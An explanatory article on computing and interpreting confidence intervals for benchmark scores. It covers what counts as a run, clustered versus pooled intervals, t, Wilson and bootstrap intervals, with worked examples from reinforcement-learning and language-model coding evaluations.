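# Confidence intervals in algorithm benchmarks: plotting them, reading their overlap, and choosing the number of runs

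## What a benchmark score estimates and what a confidence interval says about it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare algorithms such as programs that learn to control simulated robots, language models that repair software, numerical optimisers, or two versions of the same function. For most of these algorithms, the score varies from run to run. A neural network starts training from random weights, a language model samples each next word, and even a deterministic program runs a little faster or slower depending on what else the computer is doing. The score in a results table is therefore one of many that the same algorithm could have produced. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the scores of several runs. It is usually plotted with the average score as an error bar or a shaded band, and it gives the reader an idea of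 how much that average depends on chance.

### One algorithm, many scores

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it open files and run commands, and it solves a problem when its repair passes automated tests. One agent, the open model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym framework, solved 22.3% of the problems on average. Its ten results ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, although the researchers changed nothing between runs. They had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable. In practice, small effects such as floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests still change occasional words, and one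 early change can lead the agent to a different solution.

A **run** is one complete, independent execution of an algorithm on a task, giving one score; here, it is one pass through all 500 problems. A **seed** is the number that starts a random generator. The same seed reproduces the same sequence of random numbers, so changing the seed is the usual way to get a new run. Users of commercial language models often have no seed to change, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a test suite for language-model reasoning, points out, so they get a new run by sending the same request again. A **data point** is one plotted score, usually the mean over the runs of one algorithm in one condition. The 22.3% would be one data point.

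The **true mean** is the average score that unlimited runs would give, and the 22.3% is an estimate of it. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) describe each run as a draw from a distribution of possible performances and show that the mean need not resemble any single run. They trained DQN, a standard learning algorithm, 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must get up a hill. The average return (the total reward in an attempt) was about −425, but the most likely result for a single run was about −450, and some runs reached about −250. The mean here describes the algorithm's average over many runs, so a user who trains it once should expect a different result.

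### The spread of the runs and the uncertainty of their mean

Papers often confuse two measures of variation. One is the **standard deviation**, the spread of single runs around their mean. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents speed up existing programs, lists three complete scores for an agent named Hy4-Preview: 34.61, 32.74 and 40.18. Their mean is 35.84, and they lie 1.23 below, 3.10 below and 4.34 above it. The squares of these distances add up to about 29.96. Dividing by two (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3.87.

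The **standard error** measures the uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 3.87 / √3, or 2.23. With more runs it shrinks towards zero, because the average of many runs varies less than a single run. The standard deviation describes how much the algorithm's scores vary between runs on the task, so more runs give a better estimate of it but do not make it smaller.

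The standard deviation depends heavily on the benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, repeated one configuration five times and got a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of its 32 test points, 15 passed the formal check in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran one setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of how language models use external tools, and obtained scores from 57.9% to 76.8% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of that spread came from the grader, a second language model that wrote new marking criteria for every task in every run and then judged the answers against them.

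The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so **halving it takes four times as many runs**. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, five runs give a standard error of 2.41 points, 20 runs give 1.21, and 80 runs give 0.60. The first few runs therefore reduce it the most. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly afterwards, and they settled on ten. Going from five to ten cuts the standard error by only 29%.

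A "±" in a table can mean the standard deviation or the standard error. Bjarnason and colleagues report 22.3 ± 1.8%, where 1.8 is the standard deviation of ten runs; the standard error is 0.57. The tables in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018), an influential study of reproducibility, give the mean ± the standard error of five runs. One entry is 1939 ± 140, which implies a standard deviation of about 313. A reader who mistook 140 for the standard deviation would underestimate the spread of single runs by more than half.

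### What the 95% refers to

For the Qwen3-32B agent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 21.0% to 23.6% (with ten runs, the mean plus or minus 2.26 standard errors). The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced such intervals in the 1930s. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% **confidence interval** as one produced by a procedure whose intervals, in repeated sampling, have a 95% probability of containing the true value. Suppose 100 laboratories each ran the same agent ten times and calculated an interval. The intervals would differ, but about 95 of them would contain the true mean. No laboratory could tell from its own ten runs whether its interval was one of those that missed. **Coverage** is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value.

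The 95% is a property of the procedure, so it does not follow that the true mean has a 95% chance of lying between 21.0% and 23.6%. Neyman asked whether one could say so of an interval already calculated, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". Morey and colleagues show why with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the interval covers all numbers; otherwise it is empty. Before the data are collected, the interval has exactly a 50% chance of containing the true mean, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Afterwards, the interval either certainly contains the true mean or certainly does not, so the 50% does not apply to either result.

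Benchmark intervals are not so perverse, but the reasoning error is the same and very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference.

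Some statisticians do not consider the probability reading a mistake. *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) treats the observed interval as a random draw from an urn of possible intervals, 95% of which contain the true value, and objects to the 95% chiefly when there is additional information about the population. It also cites a textbook by Cox and Hinkley that accepts the reading with cautions. The exception matters for benchmarks because such information is usually available. A laboratory whose 200 earlier runs of the same agent averaged 25% would be wrong to give the range from 21.0% to 23.6% a 95% chance of containing the true value. The laboratory can legitimately combine earlier knowledge with new runs, but this requires an explicit prior distribution and produces a Bayesian credible interval instead of a confidence interval.

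A safer wording is that true means between 21.0% and 23.6% are compatible with the ten runs, given the assumptions behind the calculation. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) proposes the name "compatibility interval" for this reason. It rejects "uncertainty interval" because the range leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions.

Those assumptions can fail. Patterson and colleagues give the example of DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, where about 5% of runs end in very poor performance. Ten runs have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none of these failures, which makes the average too high and the spread too small. In this example, several common types of interval missed the true mean. A procedure that can miss this easily does not have 95% coverage, even if its intervals are labeled 95%, and a narrow bar from a few runs may mean only that those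 runs happened to agree.

A 95% confidence interval also predicts the result of a repeat study less reliably than its level suggests. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, calculate that the interval contains the repeat study's mean only about 83% of the time, even under ideal conditions and with equal standard errors. The rate is below 95% because the interval allows for the error in only one mean, but the difference between the two means includes the errors of both.

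### The terms of a comparison

Most benchmark plots are meant to support a claim that one algorithm is better than another. The **null hypothesis** is usually that there is no difference, for instance that agents A and B have the same true mean on SWE-Bench-Verified. The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were correct. If A beats B by three points with p = 0.03, two equal agents would produce a gap at least that large, relative to the noise, in about 3% of such experiments. The p-value is not the probability that the agents are equal. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

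Henderson and colleagues supplied the best-known demonstration of what can go wrong. They took TRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained it ten times on HalfCheetah-v1, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The settings were identical and only the seed changed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves, which plot average return against training time, looked like the work of two different algorithms, and the paper reports t = −9.0916 and p = 0.0016 for the difference. (The t-statistic is the gap between two means divided by its standard error.)

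Those two numbers are averages of t-tests along the entire training curve. A single test on two groups of five with a t of −9 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, so the two numbers cannot both come from one test on ten final scores. The points on the curves are not independent evidence either, because they all come from the same ten runs. One split also shows only that such an accident can happen, not how often. Still, the experiment matters because, according to Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) in *How Many Random Seeds?*, every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

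The **false positive rate** is the chance of declaring a difference when the true means are equal. A threshold of 0.05 is supposed to keep it at 5%. Colas and colleagues compared the final scores of two sets of five runs on Half-Cheetah and got p = 0.031, even though both sets came from the same DDPG code. They also estimated the false positive rate by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and testing for a difference. With five runs in each group, a test based on the bootstrap (which resamples the observed runs many times) gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

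The **effect size** is the difference between two true means. Colas and colleagues ran two variants of DDPG five times each and observed mean returns of 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382. Dividing this by the typical standard deviation of single runs, about 1,180, gives 1.2, which can be compared with results from tasks with quite different scoring scales.

**Power** is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true difference between those two variants was 1,382, a one-sided test had a power of only 49% with five runs each and 81% with ten. The comparison with five runs each missed the threshold (p = 0.10), while the one with ten runs each gave p = 0.0037. A non-significant result from a few runs is therefore weak evidence that two algorithms perform equally.

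For a given power, the smallest detectable gain shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, as the standard error does, so small improvements take many runs to establish. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, uses a standard deviation of about five percentage points between seeds. At that level of variation, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs of each configuration, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 99.

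## Deciding what counts as a run and what the interval should cover

The standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so an experimenter first has to decide what to count as a run. Ten passes of a coding agent through 500 problems produce 5,000 attempts, but treating them as 5,000 independent results would give the wrong interval for almost any purpose. The right number is either 10 or 500, depending on the claim the interval is meant to support.

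### Sources of variation

The score of an algorithm can change from one execution to the next for several reasons:

- the seed, which sets a neural network's initial weights and often the order of its training data;
- the initial conditions, such as the map or starting position in a simulated task;
- the outputs that a language model samples;
- the choice of problems, including how researchers divide data into training and test sets;
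- the grader, if a language model marks the answers;
- the set-up and current state of the machine.

Initial weights get most of the attention but are not always the largest source of variance. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that they contributed only a small part of the variance in deep-learning scores, much less than splitting the data differently into training and test sets. In reinforcement learning, Patterson and colleagues note that agents also differ in the data they receive, partly because each agent's actions affect what it observes next.

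The machine an agent runs on can affect its benchmark score as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of six percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents. The top models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart. Terminal-Bench has since calibrated the time, processor and memory limits of its tasks, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

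**An interval covers only the sources of variation that differed between runs.** Ten runs on a server with little memory give an interval for scores on that server, which may be narrow and still lie six points away from the score on a better server. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* therefore recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible. This usually widens the interval but lets it support a broader claim.

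Researchers can also narrow the claim, provided that they say so. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three language models rated how appropriately learners used a second language. The reliability of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 when the analysis treated the models as a sample of possible raters and 0.98 when it treated them as the only raters of interest. The ratings were the same, but the higher figure applies only to those three models. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that detect failures of AI agents, labels each interval with the source of variation it covers.

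If a source of variation is held constant, collecting more data of another kind does not average out its effect. For example, if a language model grades the answers and gives higher scores to one system's style, this affects every problem, so adding problems does not help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates this interaction between system and judge from the other sources of variation and concludes that only adding judges reduces it.

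### Evaluation episodes are not training runs

In reinforcement learning, a researcher might train one agent and test it in 100 episodes (complete attempts at the task). The 100 results measure how well that agent performs. The sample size for a claim about the training algorithm is the number of independent units, which here are trained agents, because another seed would have produced a different agent. The researcher therefore has only one run.

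Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much this matters. The task was to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world. The study trained two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, on 30 seeds each and tested every agent on the same 64 maps. It then repeated each test three times with the weights unchanged, so that only the agent's random choice of actions differed. For a fixed set of maps, the variance of the average score is:

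seed variance / S + seed-by-map variance / (S × M) + evaluation noise / (S × M × E)

Here S is the number of seeds, M the number of maps and E the number of tests per map. The seed-by-map variance arises because different agents do relatively well on different maps. Only adding seeds reduces the first term.

For the agent without memory, the three variances were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313. The score of one trained agent tested once on each of the 64 maps therefore has a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. Repeating the test indefinitely would reduce this only to 5.9 points, but training four agents and testing each once on every map would reduce it to 3.7. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found similarly that, in simulated control tasks with the common design of ten training runs and ten episodes per run, increasing the episodes to 100 per run brought only minor gains.

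For some measures, running more tests per agent helps a great deal. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that two consecutive test scores were above a threshold. About 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no result was evaluation noise, and repeating the tests changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. A small pilot that tests each agent several times can show which kind of repetition is worth adding.

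Episodes are the right unit if the claim is about one trained agent, such as one a company is about to deploy. Most language model evaluations also concern a single trained model. The weights are fixed, a run is one pass through the problems, and the interval does not cover the results the developer would get by retraining the model.

The calculation should include all completed runs. Henderson and colleagues pointed to published results that used only the best few of several trials. Averaging only those runs estimates what a lucky user would get, and the interval is too high and usually too narrow. Patterson and colleagues also warn against dropping outliers, because in reinforcement learning there is no prior knowledge that would easily justify it. A rule for excluding runs is safest if the experimenter writes it down before seeing any scores.

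### The same problems or new ones

A benchmark score can estimate how well an algorithm does on the exact problems in the benchmark, or how well it would do on new problems of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The estimate is usually about the same for both, but the intervals differ.

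Suppose that a model attempts N problems R times each, and that every attempt either passes or fails. Each problem has its own success probability p, which is the share of attempts that would pass in the long run. The **between-problem variance** is the variance of these probabilities across problems. The **within-problem variance** is the average of p × (1 − p), which is 0 for a problem that the model always or never solves and 0.25 for one that it solves half the time. The variance of the score is then:

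- for new problems: (between-problem variance + within-problem variance / R) / N
- for the fixed set: within-problem variance / (N × R)

The second formula omits the between-problem variance because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems with five runs each, a between-problem variance of 0.18 and a within-problem variance of 0.05. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the score's variance on either side of the score.

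| What the interval is for | Variance of the score | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | (0.18 + 0.05 / 5) / 100 = 0.0019 | 8.5 points |
| These 100 problems | 0.05 / (100 × 5) = 0.0001 | 2.0 points |
| Neither (all 500 runs pooled) | (0.18 + 0.05) / 500 = 0.00046 | 4.2 points |

The last row shows the common mistake of treating the 500 runs as independent, which would be correct for 500 different problems with one run each. With 100 problems, the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

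The **intraclass correlation** measures how similar the runs on one problem are. It is the between-problem variance divided by the sum of the two variances, here 0.18 / 0.23 = 0.78. At 1, all runs on a problem agree and repeating them adds no information, while at 0, a second run on the same problem is as informative as a run on a new one. If the interval is meant to cover new problems, pooling the runs makes it too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation), which is 2.03 in the example. The 500 runs give about as much information as single runs on 121 different problems.

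A **clustered interval** allows for this grouping. The simplest way to get one for new problems is to average the runs on each problem and treat the N averages as the data. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 146 biology tasks with three runs each. Its best score with the basic set-up was 38.4%, from the model Opus-4.5, with an interval from 31.3% to 45.4%. Pooling the 438 runs as if they were independent would have reduced the half-width from 7.1 points to about 4.6.

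Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends treating the problems as a fixed set when reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Broader questions, such as whether a training method limits what a model can solve, usually concern new problems. Ye gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is always 50%, with no sampling error. Treating 100 such problems as a random sample would still give an interval with a half-width of almost ten points, which is reasonable for performance on new problems but meaningless for the score on those 100.

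*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in general. A paper that reports only the narrow interval can conclude that one model is better at these programming problems, but not that it is better at programming in general.

The same distinction applies to Reveron-Fonseca's maps. The map variance for the agent without memory was 0.0911. With 64 test maps, that variance alone gives a half-width of about 7.4 points for claims about new maps. Only more maps, not more seeds, could reduce it.

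### How much repeated running helps

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these variances for 16 language models. Each model attempted the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, five times under each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal. A run passed only if LeetCode's own judge accepted the program. The researchers removed one problem for all models because one model was missing answers to it, which left 99 problems and 15,840 runs. The summary figures below are for the detailed prompt. Those on interval width are medians over 14 models, because two had inconsistent or uncontrollable settings.

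Pooling the runs gave an interval that was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6%, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set. In simulations with known true means, the nominal 95% pooled interval for a model resembling Qwen-Plus contained the true mean for new problems only 66.6% of the time, while the clustered interval contained it 95.6% of the time.

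Sorting the 16 models by score gives 15 adjacent pairs. Zhou and colleagues compared the models in each pair with a clustered bootstrap that resampled the same problems for both, and 12 pairs remained unresolved at the 95% level. These included the pairs among the top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%. This result concerns how the models would compare on new problems. Applying the fixed-set formula to the paper's variances separates about nine of the 15 pairs instead of three. The leaderboard therefore ranks the models fairly well on these 99 problems but poorly on programming problems in general.

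More runs would have made little difference. Even unlimited repetition can reduce the variance for new problems by a factor of at most 1 + within-problem variance / between-problem variance. The median of this factor was 1.34, so **repetition could narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%** compared with a single run. For the most variable model, the limit was 23%. Repetition adds so little because the models solved about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none.

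The best number of repeats depends on the price of a new problem. With a fixed budget, each additional run per problem means fewer problems. Minimising the variance under this constraint gives:

best R = √((within-problem variance × cost of a problem) / (between-problem variance × cost of a run))

With the variances in the study, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when adding a problem takes about 3.5 times the resources of a run, and five runs per problem are best when it takes about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little. Five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the optimum if the ratio were about 880, and 9% wider if it were about 8.8.

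If new problems take no effort to obtain, one run per problem is optimal under the formula. Researchers in optimisation, who can often generate test problems by computer, know this result from the work of Mauro Birattari. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) endorses his emphasis on more problems over more repetitions. But one run per problem cannot separate the two variances, because a model that passes a problem once might pass it every time or half the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then using the rest of the budget for more problems. One run per problem is enough for the new-problem interval, but the fixed-set interval needs at least two.

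The paper lists several limits. The study tested one benchmark, in one programming language, at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature, or a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty, would probably increase the within-problem variance and make repetition more useful. The problems were the newest available and not a random sample from a defined population, so the interval for new problems is an idealisation. The study did not check whether the models had seen the problems in training. LeetCode's time limits may also give different verdicts on identical code, and the analysis would attribute that variation to the model. The results apply to programs that a model writes in one attempt, so agents that work in many steps need separate measurements.

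### When one run affects the next

All these formulas assume that runs do not influence each other, but in software timing they often do. A program leaves data in the processor's cache and heats the chip, which can affect the next program. Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, also lists other programs on the computer and the room temperature as influences on timing. A thousand consecutive timings can agree closely because they all took place in the same cool room. Their standard error would be tiny, but it would not cover the change in timings on a warm afternoon.

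The order of the runs can make two equally fast versions appear to differ. If an experimenter times version A 30 times and then version B 30 times while the processor heats up, B will look slower. Melis recommends choosing the version for each run at random, so that both meet similar conditions and most of the disturbance cancels out in the difference between their averages. Melis proves that the error in this difference shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, as it would for independent runs, even if the disturbances follow the least favourable pattern. The proof requires that any given state of the machine adds the same time to both versions or slows them by the same factor.

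Random order cannot correct the absolute time of either program, because the machine may have been unusually warm or busy for the whole session. It also cannot make the comparison fair if the machine's state affects the programs differently. For example, a busy disk slows a program that reads many files more than one that only calculates, and no number of runs can separate this effect from a real difference in speed. So it is usually safer to compare two versions of the same function than two unrelated programs.

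Randomizing in small blocks can also bias the comparison. Many experimenters run A and B in pairs and shuffle the order within each pair. Suppose A and B are equally fast, but A slows whatever runs next by one millisecond. B always follows A when it comes second in a pair, and follows A half the time when it comes first. B therefore follows A in three quarters of its runs, while A follows itself in only one quarter. B will look half a millisecond slower on average, however many pairs are run. Choosing A or B independently at random for each run avoids this bias, as does shuffling all runs together in one large block if there are enough of them.

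Pairing may still be useful in practice because it often reduces the variance. Melis shows mathematically that a narrow interval from paired timings can be centred on the wrong value, but the argument concerns the worst case and uses no timings from real machines, so it does not show how large the bias usually is. Randomly ordered timings are not fully independent either, so the usual formula for a confidence interval does not guarantee coverage. Melis derives more cautious bounds instead.

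Runs of a language model can depend on one another too. Zhou and colleagues sent all five requests for a problem in one batch. If the provider had stored the first answer and returned it five times, the measured within-problem variance would have been zero. Pass rates for the first to fifth requests differed by at most 1.4 points, which gives no sign of dependence, but this check cannot detect an effect that is the same for all five. Researchers can test for such effects by recording the time of each request or shuffling the order of the requests.

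## Computing the interval for one data point

After deciding what counts as a run and scoring each one, an experimenter can compute the interval around the mean with a formula or by resampling the scores. The best method depends on whether the scores are measurements or passes and fails, how many runs there are, and whether a few scores are far from the rest.

### The t interval

The standard interval for a mean is:

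mean ± t multiplier × standard error

The multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution, and statistics software can compute it for any confidence level and number of runs. If the experimenter knew the true standard deviation, the multiplier for a 95% interval would be 1.96. In practice the experimenter estimates the standard deviation from the same few runs, and the estimate is often too small because the runs happened to agree. The t multiplier is larger than 1.96 to make up for this.

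| Runs | t multiplier (95%) | Half-width, in standard deviations | Actual coverage if 1.96 is used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 92% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

Take five runs with scores of 62, 71, 58, 75 and 69:

1. The mean is 335 / 5 = 67.
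2. The distances from the mean are −5, 4, −9, 8 and 2. Their squares add up to 190.
3. The standard deviation is √(190 / 4) = 6.9.
4. The standard error is 6.9 / √5 = 3.1.
5. The half-width is 2.78 × 3.1 = 8.6, so the interval runs from **58.4 to 75.6**.

With 1.96 the interval would be narrower, from 61.0 to 73.0, but intervals computed this way from five runs would contain the true mean only 88% of the time. The mistake is still common. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), for example, gives 1.96 as the multiplier for its intervals across independent runs. The name of a method can also mislead, since the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the t formula but calls it a normal-approximation interval. A reader who knows the standard error can divide the half-width by it to find the multiplier used.

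Going from three runs to five halves the interval, because the multiplier and the standard error both shrink. In Tomilin and colleagues' safety benchmark, the average half-width similarly fell from 40% of the mean with three seeds to 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The t multiplier accounts for this over many experiments, but a single interval can still be too narrow.

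The t interval is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, and usually a good approximation if they are roughly symmetric around the mean. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the individual scores to check. With two runs, the interval is still valid if the scores are normally distributed, but the multiplier is 12.7 and two scores are too few to check the distribution.

### Pass rates

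When each run either succeeds or fails, such as an agent looking for an exit or a language model answering a question, the data point is the proportion of successes. The simple formula for its interval, often called the normal or Wald interval, uses √(p(1 − p) / N) as the standard error, where p is the observed pass rate and N is the number of attempts. For 8 successes in 10, this gives 0.8 ± 0.25, or 0.55 to 1.05, although a pass rate can't exceed 1. For 10 successes in 10, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, although ten successes don't prove that the agent never fails.

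The **Wilson interval**, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both problems. The simple formula calculates the standard error at the observed pass rate. Wilson's method considers each possible true pass rate, calculates the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With S successes in N attempts, the result for a 95% interval is:

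(S + 1.92) / (N + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (N + 3.84) × √(S(N − S) / N + 0.96)

For 8 successes in 10:

1. The centre is 9.92 / 13.84 = 0.717.
2. The half-width is 1.96 / 13.84 × √(1.6 + 0.96) = 0.227.
3. The interval runs from about **0.49 to 0.94**.

The lower end is easy to check. If the true rate were 0.49, the standard error would be √(0.49 × 0.51 / 10) = 0.158, and 0.49 + 1.96 × 0.158 is 0.80, the observed rate. The centre is below 0.8 because the formula in effect adds 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to the data, which pulls the centre towards one half. The interval always stays between 0 and 1, and it has a sensible width even when every attempt has the same outcome. For example, ten successes in ten attempts give 0.72 to 1. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports 92.9% to 100% for a variant that succeeded on all 50 seeds.

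Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well different intervals work on small language-model evaluations, which are common because difficult questions with expert answers are expensive to write. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that averages of many independent values are approximately normal, which justifies the simple formula. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 evaluations for each accuracy with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Since they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each interval contained the right one.

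Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely both came close to 95% coverage at every size. For 8 successes in 10, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.48 to 0.94, almost the same as Wilson's. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary, as it is here, running from 0.44 to 0.97.

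The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the shortfall is larger for models that are nearly always right. With a true accuracy of 95% and 100 questions, the normal interval has a coverage of about 88% and the Wilson interval about 97%, calculated from the binomial distribution. On a real benchmark of 20 questions on tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found normal intervals that extended past 100% and others with zero width. They acknowledge that the normal interval works well with thousands of questions, but the Wilson interval is no worse there, and the Python library SciPy calculates it in one line.

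The Wilson interval assumes that the attempts are independent. It suits 50 seeds that each succeed or fail, or one pass through a set of problems if the claim concerns new problems of the same kind. Pooling several attempts at each problem violates this assumption, and Zhou and colleagues found that it gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. If the data point is the mean of ten pass rates, each from a complete run through the same benchmark, the ten rates are ordinary measurements and the t interval applies.

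### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. The idea is that the observed runs are the best available picture of all the runs the algorithm could produce, so drawing from them imitates repeating the experiment. The most common version, the percentile bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all.
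2. Calculate the mean of the new set.
3. Repeat this many times, usually 10,000.
4. Sort the means and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The same steps work for a median or any other summary, including many with no simple formula for the standard error, and they do not assume a normal distribution. Patterson and colleagues recommend this method as the default for most comparisons in reinforcement learning, with the t interval as a more powerful alternative if the scores look normal.

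With few runs, however, the percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow. For the five scores above, all 3,125 possible resamples give an interval from 61.4 to 72.2. It is 10.8 points wide, 37% narrower than the 17.1-point t interval, for two reasons. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that the spread of the resampled means is too small by a factor of √((n − 1) / n), or 0.89 for five runs, because the bootstrap treats the observed scores as the whole population and divides the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1. The percentile method also leaves out the uncertainty of the standard deviation, so the effective multiplier is about 1.96 instead of 2.78.

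With three runs, there are only 27 possible resamples, and one of them consists of the lowest score three times. That is 3.7% of all resamples, more than the 2.5% that the percentile bootstrap cuts off at each end. The same is true of the highest score, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores are spread symmetrically around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, and the interval misses it. **A "95%" percentile interval from three runs therefore has a coverage of about 75%.** *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares methods for training language-model agents, resamples three training seeds and then the test items within each seed. It acknowledges that with so few seeds the bootstrap distribution is discrete and the coverage only approximate.

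More bootstrap resamples only make the calculation more repeatable. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people who analyse the same data get nearly the same interval. Keeping the simulated 2.5% tail between 2.25% and 2.75% takes about 15,000.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how many runs a bootstrap interval needs on a single task. They trained an algorithm called DER 200 times on each of 26 Atari video games, repeatedly drew small sets of runs, and checked how often the interval contained the mean of all 200. Coverage close to 95% required at least 20 to 30 runs per game, and for many games 30 runs were still too few. This is a good reason not to follow Patterson and colleagues' advice when there are only five or ten runs.

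The bootstrap is more accurate than the t interval when there are many runs and the scores are skewed, with a long tail on one side. Hesterberg analysed 1,664 telephone repair times, most of them short and a few very long, and found that a 95% t interval lay entirely below the true mean about 3.5% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. The bootstrap percentile interval did so about 3.2% of the time. For a moderately skewed distribution, Hesterberg calculates that the t interval needs about 5,000 observations before the error on each side is within 10% of the intended rate.

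Formula intervals have a further problem with ratios, such as the speed-up of one program over another, because the result can depend on whether the formula is applied to the ratio or to its logarithm. Hesterberg gives a medical example in which people with high blood pressure were 2.1 times as likely to develop cardiovascular disease. The formula interval for the ratio was 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 (no difference). Using the logarithm and converting back gave 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1. An analyst could therefore pick whichever scale gave the preferred answer. The percentile interval was 1.31 to 3.70 on both scales, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the resampled values.

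### One interval for many tasks

Benchmarks often combine many tasks into one data point. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an algorithm gets about two hours of play on each of 26 games. Researchers rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then summarise the scores across all games. Papers on this benchmark typically used only three to ten runs per game.

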